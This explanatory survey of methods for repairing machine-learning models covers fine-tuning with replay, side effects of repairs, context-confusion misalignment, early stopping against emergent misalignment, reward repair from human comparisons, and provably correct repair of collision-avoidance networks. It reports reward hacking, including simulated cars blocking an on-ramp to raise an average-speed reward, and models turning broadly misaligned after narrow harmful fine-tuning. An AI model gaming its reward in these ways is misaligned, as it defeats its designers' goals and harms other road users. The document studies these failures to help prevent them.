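*When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, the study that tested a repaired model with black images, also compares several of these choices, using Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. The researchers generated 2.5 million pairs of yes/no questions from existing image annotations. The two questions in each pair are about the same image and have opposite answers, such as "Is the car above the skateboard?" and "Is the car below the skateboard?" The model got at least one question wrong in 22.2% of the pairs.

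Many of these apparent failures came from wrong labels. When one of the researchers checked 100 failures, 45 were clear model errors, 37 had a wrong label and 18 were ambiguous. The team therefore had three other models answer the questions without seeing the labels, and kept only pairs where the majority's answers matched both labels. This left about a third of the failures checked this way.

The team trained the model on 12,000 of these pairs and tested it on 1,500 held-out pairs with different images. Repair accuracy is the share of those 1,500 pairs in which the model gets both questions right. The original model scored 10.0% instead of zero, probably because the test instructions differed slightly from those the team had used to find the failures.

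Repair pairs and replay examples each contributed half of the training loss. The 12,000 replay examples included image descriptions, open questions and text-only instructions, and two thirds of them used the original model's answer as the target.

The team also compared two kinds of target for the repair questions. A terse target is just "Yes" or "No", while a corrective target adds the relevant fact, as in "No, there is one toilet, not six." Corrective targets average about 11 tokens (words or parts of words), so the yes/no decision accounts for only 9.2% of the loss. To raise this share, the researchers multiplied the loss on the first token by a weight w. In a target of length L, the decision's share becomes w/(w + L − 1), or 16.9% for w = 2.

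The table shows one training run for each version. The middle columns come from RePOPE, a separate benchmark that asks whether an object is in a picture. The last column uses pairs the team selected regardless of whether the model failed them.

| Version | Repair accuracy | RePOPE: share of answers that are Yes | RePOPE: share of Yes answers that are right | Accuracy on unselected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
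| Original model | 10.0% | 44.1% | 92.4% | 87.4% |
| Terse targets | 84.0% | 51.7% | 81.3% | 93.7% |
| Corrective targets, w = 1 | 80.5% | 42.0% | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Corrective targets, w = 2 (final choice) | 82.8% | 43.6% | 92.7% | 92.8% |
| Corrective targets, w = 8 | 83.9% | 46.7% | 88.0% | 93.3% |
| Final choice with no replay | 84.1% | 65.2% | 66.6% | 93.6% |
| Final choice with 3,000 replay examples | 83.5% | 47.1% | 87.7% | 92.2% |
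| Final choice with 24,000 replay examples | 82.7% | 41.6% | 94.6% | 93.3% |

With replay fixed at 12,000 examples, terse targets gave the highest repair accuracy, so the researchers' preregistered rule selected them. But terse targets also made the model answer Yes more often, and wrong Yes answers rose from about 3% of all RePOPE questions to about 10%. Accuracy on the unselected pairs was also highest with terse targets, so that test didn't reveal the problem either. Doubling the weight on the decision recovered most of the repair accuracy that corrective targets had lost, without this side effect.

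Leaving out replay did much more damage, even though that version had half as many training steps. Wrong Yes answers rose to about 22% of RePOPE questions, and the score on NaturalBench, another test of visual questions, fell by 13.8 points. Three thousand replay examples prevented most of the increase in wrong Yes answers. Doubling the replay set from 12,000 to 24,000 examples made little difference to repair accuracy.

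### Damage outside the held-out failures

The 747 unselected pairs are a better measure of what the repair changed, although one researcher labelled them all. Over five training runs, average accuracy on them rose from 87.4% to 92.4%. The update corrected 73.8% of the pairs that the original model got wrong and broke 4.9% of those it got right. The gain came from questions about spatial relations, where accuracy rose from 66.7% to 96.8%. In a single run, training on verified pairs drawn at random, regardless of whether the original model had failed on them, gave nearly the same overall accuracy (92.0%) but corrected fewer held-out failures (73.4%).

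The model corrected 88.9% of the held-out negation failures, but its accuracy on unselected negation pairs fell from 88.7% to 79.7%. The whole loss came from questions about objects that weren't in the picture, such as whether there is no toaster to the left of a knife. Only 6.1% of the negation pairs in the repair set involved absent objects, so the model learned wording patterns that suited objects in the picture. As with the dialect threats, the repair set contained too few similar cases where the new behaviour would be wrong.

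Training on unverified failures did much more harm. Accuracy on negations about absent objects fell from 88.0% to 4.0%, and accuracy on all the unselected pairs fell to 80.8%, below the original model's. This harm didn't show up on the five benchmarks the team used during development.

Replay itself lowered accuracy on another test, in which the model sees two images and chooses the one that matches a caption, then does the same for the opposite caption. The original model usually described both images first and got both choices right in 74.3% of cases. After the repair, it usually answered only "First" or "Second", and its accuracy fell to 49.6%. Training on the replay data alone resulted in 48.4% accuracy, so the drop occurred even without the repair pairs. The replay set had no questions about two images.

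When the team replaced some of the replay examples with two-image questions, accuracy recovered to 76.0% in the first run but averaged only 62.0% over five runs. A developer who stopped after the first run would have thought the problem was solved. The study covers one model and uses questions built from templates, so these percentages may not apply to other repairs.

### Good examples that cause harm in another context

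An update can also cause harm even when every training example is appropriate. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models on examples of behaviour that is acceptable in one setting but harmful in another. The examples covered selecting farm animals by sex, keeping or sharing research data, and describing dangerous acts such as animals jumping from cliffs. The test questions concerned equal treatment of men and women, the privacy of users' data, and people's physical safety.

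Each subject had 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test questions. Another language model scored the answers, and the table gives the share it classified as misaligned before and after training on that subject's examples.

| Model | Gender equality | Privacy | Physical safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6% to 34.4% | 1.0% to 11.9% | 6.9% to 18.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6% to 29.2% | 0.2% to 15.3% | 6.3% to 17.0% |
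| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0% to 43.6% | 2.4% to 31.2% | 25.8% to 31.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.4% to 51.1% | 2.2% to 28.2% | 20.9% to 27.2% |

The rate rose by no more than about four points on any of three general alignment benchmarks, so a developer who ran only those could easily miss the problem.

Bakman and colleagues explain the effect using a single layer of a network. If the layer turns an internal representation h into hW, changing its weights W by ΔW changes the output by hΔW. Similar representations therefore receive similar changes. The models represented the training and test questions in similar ways, and fine-tuning shifted those representations in similar directions. When the team made the training representations less like those of the test questions during fine-tuning, misalignment fell substantially in most cases.

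The researchers generated the test questions to resemble the training examples closely, so these rates probably overstate how often the problem occurs in practice. Rewording the privacy questions reduced the effect but didn't remove it. They also found a smaller-scale example in Dolly, an existing instruction dataset. Training on 391 questions about choosing between options, such as which vehicle to avoid, led to more unfair answers about groups of people than training on 391 random Dolly questions.

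The choice of replay data made a large difference. In the privacy task, adding up to 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably reduce misalignment, but adding 50 good answers about users' privacy brought it back to about the original rate. A developer should therefore look for settings where the repaired behaviour would be wrong and include examples from them. This takes little effort once the developer knows the setting, but Bakman and colleagues have no general way to find such settings in advance.

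### Stopping before the damage appears

If the model learns the correction before side effects develop, the developer can keep a version saved before they appear. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested this on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They trained 12 open models to write insecure code and saved a version every few steps. They also trained each model on secure code for comparison.

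Only two of the 12 models became consistently misaligned, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In five of the seven cases, counting repeated runs separately, Schreiber and Goldstein could stop training before the misalignment became statistically significant and keep at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. In the other two, they could keep 75% and 87%. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the last safe version came at step 8 of 40, when the model had already learned 93.3% of the task.

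Early stopping worked less well on harmful medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning 38.6% of the task, and none could keep 90% of the task performance without misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that this is because reckless medical advice is much closer than insecure code to the benchmark's questions about harm and safety. A repair may also be hard to separate from its side effects when the two involve closely related behaviour, such as friendly messages and threats in the same dialect.

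Both tasks taught the models something harmful, so the experiment doesn't measure how well early stopping protects a real repair. Schreiber and Goldstein also counted a version as safe if it didn't differ from the comparison model by a statistically significant amount, which could hide a small effect. Early stopping requires a test for the right side effect. They couldn't save intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they instead trained it with 3% of the default step size, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

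### Erasing the influence of harmful examples

If wrong labels caused the failure, the developer can try to remove their influence. Tanno and colleagues first find the training examples that conflict with the correct answers to the known failures. They fit a temporary copy of the model to those failures, using the penalty for moving away from the old parameters. They then score each original training example:

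r = log(probability of its label under the old model) − log(probability under the temporary copy)

Suppose the old classifier gives a training message's label, "remove", a probability of 90%, and the temporary copy gives it 30%. Then r, the natural logarithm of the old probability divided by the new one, is 1.10, so the label conflicts with the correction. If the probability rises from 90% to 92%, r is −0.02 and the example can stay. This check takes one extra round of training, whereas testing each example by retraining without it would take thousands.

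The second step starts again from the old model and raises the loss on the conflicting examples, while the same penalty keeps the parameters near their old values. The known failures help determine which examples to erase, but the model doesn't train directly on those failures in this step.

Tanno and colleagues tested the method on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs) after swapping some labels, such as 1 with 7 and cat with dog. Using their scores, they found the wrong labels sooner than with earlier methods. On MNIST, erasing the selected examples was much better than an older deletion method at balancing the correction of failures with the preservation of other answers. On CIFAR-10, the new method's best accuracy on failures was 5% higher, but the older method did slightly better on the remaining images.

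In another test, the researchers added random visual noise to some training images. The method kept most of these images, and removing the images it selected corrected more failures than removing all the noisy ones. A training example that looks defective may therefore do little harm.

These are small datasets with mostly artificial faults, so they provide little evidence about large language models. The method also needs the original training data. It could help the moderation platform if annotators had wrongly labelled dialect messages as offensive, but erasing examples can't teach the model a dialect missing from the training data.

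### Training a small circuit, and repairing repeatedly

A developer can also limit the update to the parts of the network that seem to cause the failure. Some methods of this kind can prove that the result is correct for stated inputs. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, offer no such proof, but their method works on language models with about 8 billion parameters. It looks for a circuit, a small set of internal units that affect the error:

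1. The developer collects questions the model gets wrong, with minimally corrected answers, and questions it gets right.
2. With the weights frozen, the system searches for units that it can switch off to make the corrected answers more likely while preserving the correct ones.
3. It refines the selection by letting the model write several answers to each failed question and rewarding the better ones.
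4. It switches units back on if the correction doesn't depend on them.
5. The developer fine-tunes only the weights of the remaining units on the corrected answers.

For a mixture of failures in school mathematics, the circuits contained about 1.5% of the eligible units. The table compares the results with those of a LoRA adapter trained on the same repair data. The mathematics score comes from GSM8K, a public test of word problems, and the other score averages eight benchmarks that the repair didn't target.

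| Version | Qwen3-8B: mathematics | Qwen3-8B: other tests | Llama-3.1-8B: mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B: other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 66.6% | 73% | 62.4% |
| LoRA | 88% | 66.8% | 50% | 56.6% |
| RESCUE | 91% | 66.6% | 77% | 61.3% |

The adapter severely damaged the Llama model, although it also trained only a small number of parameters. But Liu and colleagues don't mention any replay for the adapter, while RESCUE used questions the model already got right when it searched for the circuit. Some of RESCUE's advantage may therefore come from that extra protection.

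The circuits also depended partly on wording. For five sets of similar problems, switching off the circuit raised Qwen's accuracy by 87 points on average. After Liu and colleagues reworded the problems, switching off the same circuits raised it by only 15 points. For Llama, the average gain fell from 75 to 46 points.

Deployed models usually need several repairs over time. Liu and colleagues repaired the five sets of problems one after another, each time starting from the latest version of the model. Average accuracy across all five sets rose from 1.8% to 90.8% for Qwen and from 19.6% to 92.6% for Llama. By the end, no earlier repair had lost more than eight points. But these scores include the training examples, so they are stronger evidence that the models retained the corrections than that the corrections generalised.

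The repairs harmed Llama's other abilities more than Qwen's. After all five repairs, the average score on the eight other tests fell by 0.4 points for Qwen and by 2.0 points for Llama, whose largest drop from any one of these repairs alone had been 1.25 points. Llama's score on a harder mathematics test also fell, from 48% to 42%.

Small losses can therefore add up even when each repair looks acceptable. On the moderation platform, if seven successive repairs each raised the error rate on other messages by the permitted 0.1 percentage points, the rate would go from 3% to 3.7%. The developer can catch this by comparing each new version with both the original model and the previous version, and by keeping the held-out failures from every earlier repair in the tests.

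## Repairing models and reward functions by asking people to compare outputs

To train on a repair set, a developer needs a correct answer for each example, and sometimes nobody can supply one. For example, a city official may quickly see which of two lockdown plans is better but be unable to write the best plan.

In other cases, the fault is in the goal the developer set. Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores each step and training adjusts the agent to raise its total score. If the reward function measures the wrong thing, correcting individual actions doesn't fix it, and further training can bring the fault back. In one example of what researchers call reward hacking, a traffic simulation rewarded self-driving cars for the average speed of all vehicles. The cars learned to block the on-ramp, which kept the highway fast because no other vehicles could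 get onto it.

### From comparisons to rewards

In a preference comparison, a person sees two outputs and says which is better. The Bradley-Terry formula links these choices to rewards:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If one chatbot reply has a reward of 2 and another has a reward of 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer the first 73% of the time. Conversely, if 73 of 100 people prefer the first reply, the estimated difference in reward is ln(73/27), or about 1. Only differences matter, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the predictions. In practice, a neural network calculates the rewards, and training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot to maximise the learned reward, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

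The formula treats disagreement as random and more common when two outputs are close in quality. It can't represent every kind of inconsistency. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, it predicts that 88% will prefer A to C. If people instead split evenly between A and C, no set of rewards fits all three results. A bias shared by annotators causes a different problem, because their choices can be perfectly consistent. If they favour longer replies regardless of content, the network will learn to reward length.

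### Correcting a hand-written reward

Learning a reward from scratch can take a great many comparisons, and it discards whatever the designers already knew. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the hand-written reward, which they call the proxy, and learn a correction g to add to it. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), also needs a reference policy. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the reference can be an older system or a rough imitation of a few human demonstrations. Each round has four steps:

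1. The developer trains the agent on the proxy plus the current correction. In the first round the correction is zero, so the agent learns to exploit the proxy.
2. The agent and the reference policy each perform the task k times.
3. Someone compares every run by the agent with every run by the reference, which makes k² comparisons.
4. The developer refits the correction to all the comparisons so far and starts the next round.

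An agent trained on a faulty reward seeks out whatever that reward overvalues, so its own runs show where the reward needs correcting. DAgger uses the agent's own runs for a similar reason.

Different changes to the reward can fit the same comparison but lead to different behavior. Suppose the proxy gives 5 to a run that blocks the ramp, 3 to a reference run, and 4 to a way of merging that neither policy has used. People prefer the reference run. Raising its reward to 7.2 would fit their choices, but the agent would then copy the reference run. Lowering the blocking run's reward to 0.8 would fit them equally well, but the agent would then switch to the new way of merging.

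PBRR favours the second option by choosing g to minimise

L_pref + λ₁ × (average of g(run 1)² + g(run 2)² where the proxy ranked the pair correctly) + λ₂ × (average of g(preferred run)² where it ranked the pair wrongly).

L_pref measures how badly the repaired reward predicts people's choices. The second term discourages changes where the proxy's ranking already matches people's. The third keeps the correction to the preferred run small, so most of the change falls on the worse run. The weights on the second and third terms shrink as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so the comparisons can eventually override both terms.

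This works best when the proxy scores bad behaviour too highly. In a constructed case with n possible actions, PBRR finds the best one after a single comparison, while comparing random pairs takes n/2 comparisons on average. But the search can stop too early. If people prefer the new way of merging to the reference, their preference matches the proxy's scores of 4 and 3. PBRR then doesn't change the reward, and the agent may never try a better behaviour that the proxy scores at 2.

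### What the regret bound covers

Regret is the total true reward a learner loses over T rounds by trying policies other than the best one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that the regret of one version of PBRR grows roughly as √T, so the average regret per round roughly halves when the number of rounds quadruples. The proof assumes that a run's total true reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the features and weights stay within known limits, and that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

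This version keeps track of every policy that could still be the best. It compares the agent with the reference only if both are among these policies and the comparison is nearly as informative as the best available one. Otherwise it compares the most informative pair. The bound matches that of an earlier preference-learning method, apart from an extra constant factor of at least 1, so it doesn't prove that starting from a hand-written reward saves any comparisons.

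The experiments used a simpler version that always compares the agent with the reference, because tracking every possible best policy is impractical with neural networks. The regret bound doesn't apply to this version. A separate theorem shows that once a round leaves the agent's policy unchanged, that policy is at least as good as the reference. The theorem assumes error-free comparisons of every run the two policies could produce, and its guarantee is weak if the reference is poor.

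### How many comparisons PBRR needed

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with known faults in the reward:

| Task | Fault in the proxy reward | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes in a small grid | Rewards a sprinkler that only makes the tomatoes look watered | 361 |
| Merging traffic | Measures average speed instead of journey time | 361 |
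| Insulin doses for a diabetic patient | Measures the cost of treatment instead of health | 1,521 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | 6,241 |

After two rounds, PBRR did substantially better than learning a reward from scratch on three of the tasks and equally well on traffic. Two rounds took 722 comparisons for the two smallest tasks and 12,482 for the largest. The results are learning curves, with no overall ratio for how many fewer comparisons PBRR needed. In the tomato task, learning from scratch was still unreliable after 1,800 comparisons. The learned reward function rewarded the agent for being on a tomato square, so the agent stayed on one instead of watering the rest.

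One competing method also corrected the proxy and used the same number of comparisons, but it compared only the agent's own runs, choosing pairs on which several learned rewards differed. In the tomato task, its agent found only the tomatoes on the way to the sprinkler. Giving this method PBRR's learning objective let it match PBRR's performance only in the traffic task. PBRR's benefit therefore depended on which runs people compared, as well as on starting from a proxy.

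However, a program made the choices instead of people, by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the true reward. A little extra noise made no difference in the tomato task, but doubling the noise lowered performance. With doubled noise, a comparison that was right 90% of the time is right only 75% of the time. Real annotators would also have to judge insulin records 1,920 steps long, and they seem likely to make mistakes.

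The method also failed to reach near-optimal performance in the tomato task when the proxy was random and so carried no information about the goal. In the insulin task, training for much longer on the repaired reward made the agent worse, so a repair that works at first may fail with more training.

### Noisy labels first, then comparisons

Comparisons can also correct a model that predicts a number. *A Probabilistic Approach for Model Alignment with Human Comparisons* (Cao and Bayati, 2024) simulates a company that estimates demand from 1,000 product features and 2,000 noisy observations. The fitted model gave price a coefficient of +0.47 when the true value was −0.5, so it predicted that raising the price would raise demand. A manager would reject that prediction even without knowing the right coefficient.

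Their scheme first fits a Lasso regression, which sets most coefficients to exactly zero and so selects the features that seem to matter. It then refines each remaining coefficient in turn:

1. The system takes the middle of the current range of plausible values and forms two models, one with a slightly lower coefficient and one with a slightly higher one.
2. A person sees both models' predictions for the same case and picks the more plausible. For an electric car, these might be that buyers would pay $52,000 or $41,000.
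3. The system repeats the comparison until the answers clearly favour one side. If they still don't after a set number of repeats, it accepts the current value, because the two models are hardest to tell apart when they are equally far from the truth.
4. Otherwise it shifts probability towards the favoured side and returns to step 1.

Suppose the plausible values start out spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the system gives 80% of the probability to the side each answer favours. An answer of "higher" then moves the median from 0.5 to about 0.69. Later answers can move it back below 0.5, which can't happen in ordinary binary search.

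Comparisons can't restore a feature that the first stage missed. If the Lasso drops the feature that explains the failure, people choose between two models that both lack it. Cao and Bayati therefore recommend keeping features that may be irrelevant, since comparisons can later push their coefficients back towards zero if they are.

### When comparisons beat more labels

Let σ² be the variance of the noise in the labels, s the number of features that matter, and ε the error the developer will accept. Ignoring constants and logarithms, labels alone require about σ²s/ε² examples. The comparison stage requires about s^(1+κ)/ε^(2κ) answers, where κ describes how quickly people's accuracy falls towards 50% as the models approach the truth. Comparisons therefore need fewer answers, for small ε, when

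σ²/s^κ > ε^(2−2κ).

The first stage needs labels too, but their number doesn't grow as the developer demands more precision.

With σ = 2, s = 10 and ε = 0.1, labels alone require about 4,000 examples. The comparison stage requires about 10 answers if κ = 0, 316 if κ = 0.5 and 10,000 if κ = 1. Halving the error takes four times as many labels, because each label stays just as noisy. But if people can still tell which of two close models is better, each comparison rules out a large part of the remaining range. In simulations with a noise level of 2 and ten relevant features, the two-stage scheme did better only when κ was below about 0.4. The formula without constants would put that limit above 0.75, so the constants matter in practice.

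To measure κ with people, Cao and Bayati showed online workers pictures of scattered points. Some workers estimated the number of points, and others chose the closer of two estimates. The direct estimates had a standard deviation of about 30, on pictures such as one with 32 points. The estimate of κ was 0.33, with a standard error of about 0.25, so it is very uncertain. The fitted formula implies that when the midpoint of the two options was 10 away from the true count, workers chose correctly only about 57% of the time, so a single answer gives little information.

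They also tried to predict how much money Kickstarter projects would raise relative to their goals. Each method had the same total number of queries, and the mixed methods used 10% of them for comparisons, which a simulated expert answered. The scores are R², the share of variation that the model explains. A negative score means the model predicts worse than always guessing the average.

| Total queries | Labels only | Labels, then actively chosen comparisons | Labels, then passively sampled comparisons |
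|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.009 | 0.062 | −0.019 |
| 150 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.057 |
| 250 | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.130 |
| 500 | 0.249 | 0.234 | 0.218 |

Actively chosen comparisons helped when labels were scarce but slightly hurt at 500 queries, and passively sampled ones never helped. The last column also used a different update, which fitted all the comparisons at once. When Cao and Bayati used that update with the actively chosen pairs, the score rose to 0.042 at 100 queries but fell to 0.067 at 250. Well-chosen comparisons therefore also needed a suitable update.

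Each comparison covered eight projects but counted as a single query, which favours comparisons when queries are counted. The simulated expert had also learned from all 56,818 training projects, far more than the model it was correcting. Results were similar with three Claude models as judges. Their comparisons raised the score by 0.063 to 0.086 at 100 queries and lowered it by 0.037 to 0.141 at 500. The weakest judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, chose correctly 59% of the time at 100 queries but 52% from 300 onwards, because the first-stage model was better by then and the pairs Haiku had to judge were closer.

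### Choosing pairs for a language model's reward

A developer who learns a reward for a language model has to choose which of thousands of possible pairs of replies to have people compare. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compared eight ways of choosing, including random selection and rules based on uncertainty or diversity. They used replies from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness.

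The best rules came from the classical statistics of experimental design. D-optimality represents each pair by d, the difference between the two replies' internal features, and by p, the predicted probability that people prefer the first reply. It picks the batch with the largest

determinant of Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model expects an even split and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure, so predictable comparisons contribute little. The determinant is large only if the differences point in many directions. With two features, the determinant is zero for two evenly balanced pairs that both differ only in the first feature. It rises to 0.0625 if one pair differs by one unit in the first feature only and the other by one unit in the second only.

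D-optimality and a variant that also accounts for earlier comparisons did better than random selection and the other rules, and their results varied less between runs. Shen and colleagues show these margins as curves and give no overall percentage, so the benchmark is better evidence for the ranking than for how many comparisons a developer would save. The two best rules did better with smaller batches and more frequent retraining. Comparing replies to different prompts improved efficiency for most rules, especially the one that picks the most evenly balanced pairs.

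Here too, existing reward models replaced human annotators. D-optimality favours pairs on which the model predicts a near-even split in preferences. If people tend to judge those pairs carelessly or with a shared bias, the advantage over random selection could be smaller with human annotators.

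## Repairs that are proved correct for stated inputs

Tests on held-out examples estimate how often a repaired model still fails. For some networks, the developer can also prove that no failure remains within a stated range of inputs. The proof requires a formal specification of one or more properties. Each property has an input set and an output set, and the network satisfies it if every input in the input set produces an output in the output set.

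### A property of a collision-avoidance network

Researchers often test these repairs on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for unmanned aircraft. It has 45 small neural networks, each with 13,350 parameters. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible advisories, such as a left turn or "clear of conflict". The system follows the advisory with the lowest score.

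Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*, write out one of the system's ten safety properties:

- Input set: the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at 60 feet per second or less, while the drone flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. The two angles can take any value.
- Output set: all combinations of scores in which "clear of conflict" doesn't have the highest score.

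So when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the network must never rank "clear of conflict" last.

The input set contains infinitely many situations, so nobody can test them all. A verifier is a program that tries to prove the property for the whole set. One verifier, DeepPoly, starts with the range of each input and calculates a range for every unit in the network, layer by layer. For example, if a unit adds two inputs that each lie between 0 and 1, its total lies between 0 and 2. Suppose the final ranges are 0.1 to 0.4 for "clear of conflict" and 0.5 to 0.9 for a left turn. Then "clear of conflict" can never have the highest score, which proves the property.

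If the ranges overlap, the property may still hold, because the calculated ranges can be wider than the real ones. Splitting the input set into smaller parts usually narrows them. A verifier can therefore end with a proof, a counterexample (an input that violates the property) or no answer, for instance if it runs out of time. *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that verification has found violations in 35 of the 45 networks.

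### Training on counterexamples

In counterexample-guided repair, the verifier supplies the new data:

1. The verifier checks the network. If it proves the property, the repair is finished.
2. If it finds a counterexample, the developer adds that input to the repair set.
3. The developer updates the network so that it satisfies the property on every counterexample found so far, while still doing its ordinary task well. The process then returns to step 1.

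Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, write step 3 as

minimise J(θ), subject to f(net(xᵢ)) ≥ 0 for every counterexample xᵢ.

Here θ is the network's parameters, J measures how badly the network does its ordinary task, and f is at least zero exactly when the output is in the permitted set. If the process stops with a proof, the property holds everywhere in the input set. If step 3 also found the true minimum, the repaired network has the lowest J of any network that satisfies the property. Any such network also satisfies the property on the counterexamples, so its J cannot be below that minimum.

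Whether the process always stops depends on the model and the verifier. Boetius and colleagues prove the following results, assuming in every row but the last that the verifier returns the worst violation.

| Model and input set | Does the process always stop? |
|---|---|
| Linear regression, bounded input set | Yes |
| Linear classifier or single neuron, a range for each input | Yes |
| Neural network, bounded input set (as in ACAS Xu) | Unknown |
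| Neural network, unbounded input set | No |
| Even linear regression, if the verifier may return any violation | No |

For a linear model, the worst violation is always at a corner of the input set. If five inputs each have a range, the set has 32 corners, so the process can add at most 32 counterexamples. In a neural network, the worst violation can be anywhere in the set and can move after each update.

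A simple model shows what can go wrong in the last row. Its output is θ − x, where x is between 0 and 1, and the output must never be negative. θ therefore has to be at least 1, and the developer wants the smallest θ that works. If θ starts at 0, the worst counterexample is x = 1, and correcting it completes the repair. But a verifier that stops at any violation might return x = 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on towards 1/2. Each update raises θ just enough to correct the latest counterexample, so θ never exceeds 1/2 and the repair never finishes.

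Boetius and colleagues never saw this happen in their experiments. Accepting the first violation made the repair faster in 97% of the ACAS Xu cases. Searching for the worst violation usually reduced the number of rounds, but each search took longer. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, they saved more time by starting with a falsifier, a quick search that can find violations but can't prove there are none. They used the slower verifier only when the falsifier found nothing more.

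The process can fail even when a repair exists. For linear models that predict where a database stores a record, Boetius and colleagues could solve for all the corners at once, which finds a repair whenever one exists. With this method, 72% of the models met the stricter of two error limits, compared with 58% and 30% for two methods based on counterexamples.

Dong and colleagues instead keep halving the input set until the verifier either proves the property for a part or can't split that part further. They then repair a separate copy of the network for each failing part by fixing the outputs of a few units, and a switch sends each input to the right copy. One counterexample was usually enough for each part, because violations within a small part are very similar. This succeeded in 95% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset, and took a few minutes on average.

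### A verifier and a human labeller as sources of data

A verifier either returns a counterexample or proves that none exists, as Beygelzimer and colleagues assumed a search query would. It also applies the property exactly, without the mistakes and disagreements of human annotators.

However, the property often doesn't determine the right answer. A counterexample to the ACAS Xu property shows that "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score, but it doesn't give the five correct scores. Someone has to supply those scores before the network can be trained on the counterexample in the ordinary way. BIRDNN, a system by Liang and colleagues, derives them from the network's own acceptable outputs. For each violating input, it averages the acceptable outputs closest to the wrong output and uses the average as the new target. If the average violates the property, it uses the single closest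 acceptable output instead.

The verifier also searches only the specified input set, and it may return situations that never occur in practice. Users can report failures that nobody anticipated. If the developer forgot to include head-on approaches in the set, a proof would not cover them, but a pilot's report could reveal the omission.

### Provable Repair: solving for the weight change

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, directly calculate the smallest correction to one layer. Many networks use ReLU units, which add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive, or zero if not. Changing a weight therefore affects both how much a unit contributes and which inputs switch it on. This makes it very hard to calculate which change will correct a given output.

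Sotoudeh and Thakur separate the two effects by making two copies of the network. The activation copy stays fixed and determines which units are on. The value copy uses those on/off settings to calculate the output. At first, the pair gives the same outputs as the original network. If the developer then changes one layer of the value copy, the output for any input is a linear function of the weight changes.

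In their example, a small network outputs −0.5 for the input 0.5, and −1 for the input 1.5. The developer wants an output between −1 and −0.8 for 0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 for 1.5. If a and b are the changes to two of the weights, the new outputs are

−0.5 − 0.5a and −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b.

The smallest total change that works is a = 0.6 and b ≈ 1.13, which gives −0.8 and −0.2. Finding it is a linear program, a standard problem that software can solve efficiently. The solver either finds the smallest change to the chosen layer of the value copy that corrects every listed input, or proves that no change to that layer can.

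The method can also cover infinitely many inputs if they form a polytope, a region with flat sides, such as the whole range from 0.5 to 1.5. A ReLU network divides such a region into pieces and is linear on each piece. Changes to the value copy don't move the boundaries between the pieces, so if the output is acceptable at every corner of a piece, it is acceptable throughout the piece. The example has a boundary at 1, so the solver checks 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

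The method has to check the input 1 twice, once for each piece, because the repaired pieces may no longer meet there. With the changes above, the output jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47 as the input passes 1. In *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023) rule out the method for robot control because of such jumps.

### Provable Repair compared with fine-tuning

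Sotoudeh and Thakur compared Provable Repair with two kinds of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning updated every layer and was meant to continue until the network got the whole repair set right. Cautious fine-tuning updated one layer, penalised large changes, and stopped when accuracy began to fall on a held-out quarter of the repair set. All three methods used the same repair data or samples from the same regions, so the experiments compare ways of updating a network rather than choosing data.

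One task was to repair an image classifier on 752 photographs that such networks often get wrong. Another was to repair a digit classifier that was 96.5% accurate on clear images and 19.5% on foggy ones. The repair set for the digit classifier was 100 lines, each running from a clear image to a foggy version of it, so it included every amount of fog in between. The table gives full fine-tuning results for two training settings, and gives other results as ranges where they depended on the settings or the layer.

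| Method | Photographs: repair set correct | Photographs: accuracy lost on ordinary images | Digits: accuracy gained on new foggy images | Digits: accuracy lost on clear images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provable Repair | 100% | 5.3 points | 42.9 to 46.0 points | 2.4 to 5.9 points |
| Full fine-tuning, setting 1 | 100% | 15.4 points | 37.7 points | 31.4 points |
| Full fine-tuning, setting 2 | 100% | 13.4 points | 60.0 points | 3.2 points |
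| Cautious fine-tuning | 18.2% to 19.4% | none | 0.5 to 12.9 points | 0.05 to 0.6 points |

In the test on photographs, Provable Repair lost much less accuracy on ordinary images than full fine-tuning did, but its figure is for the layer that did best on those same images. The photographs had no common fault, so Sotoudeh and Thakur couldn't measure whether the correction generalised.

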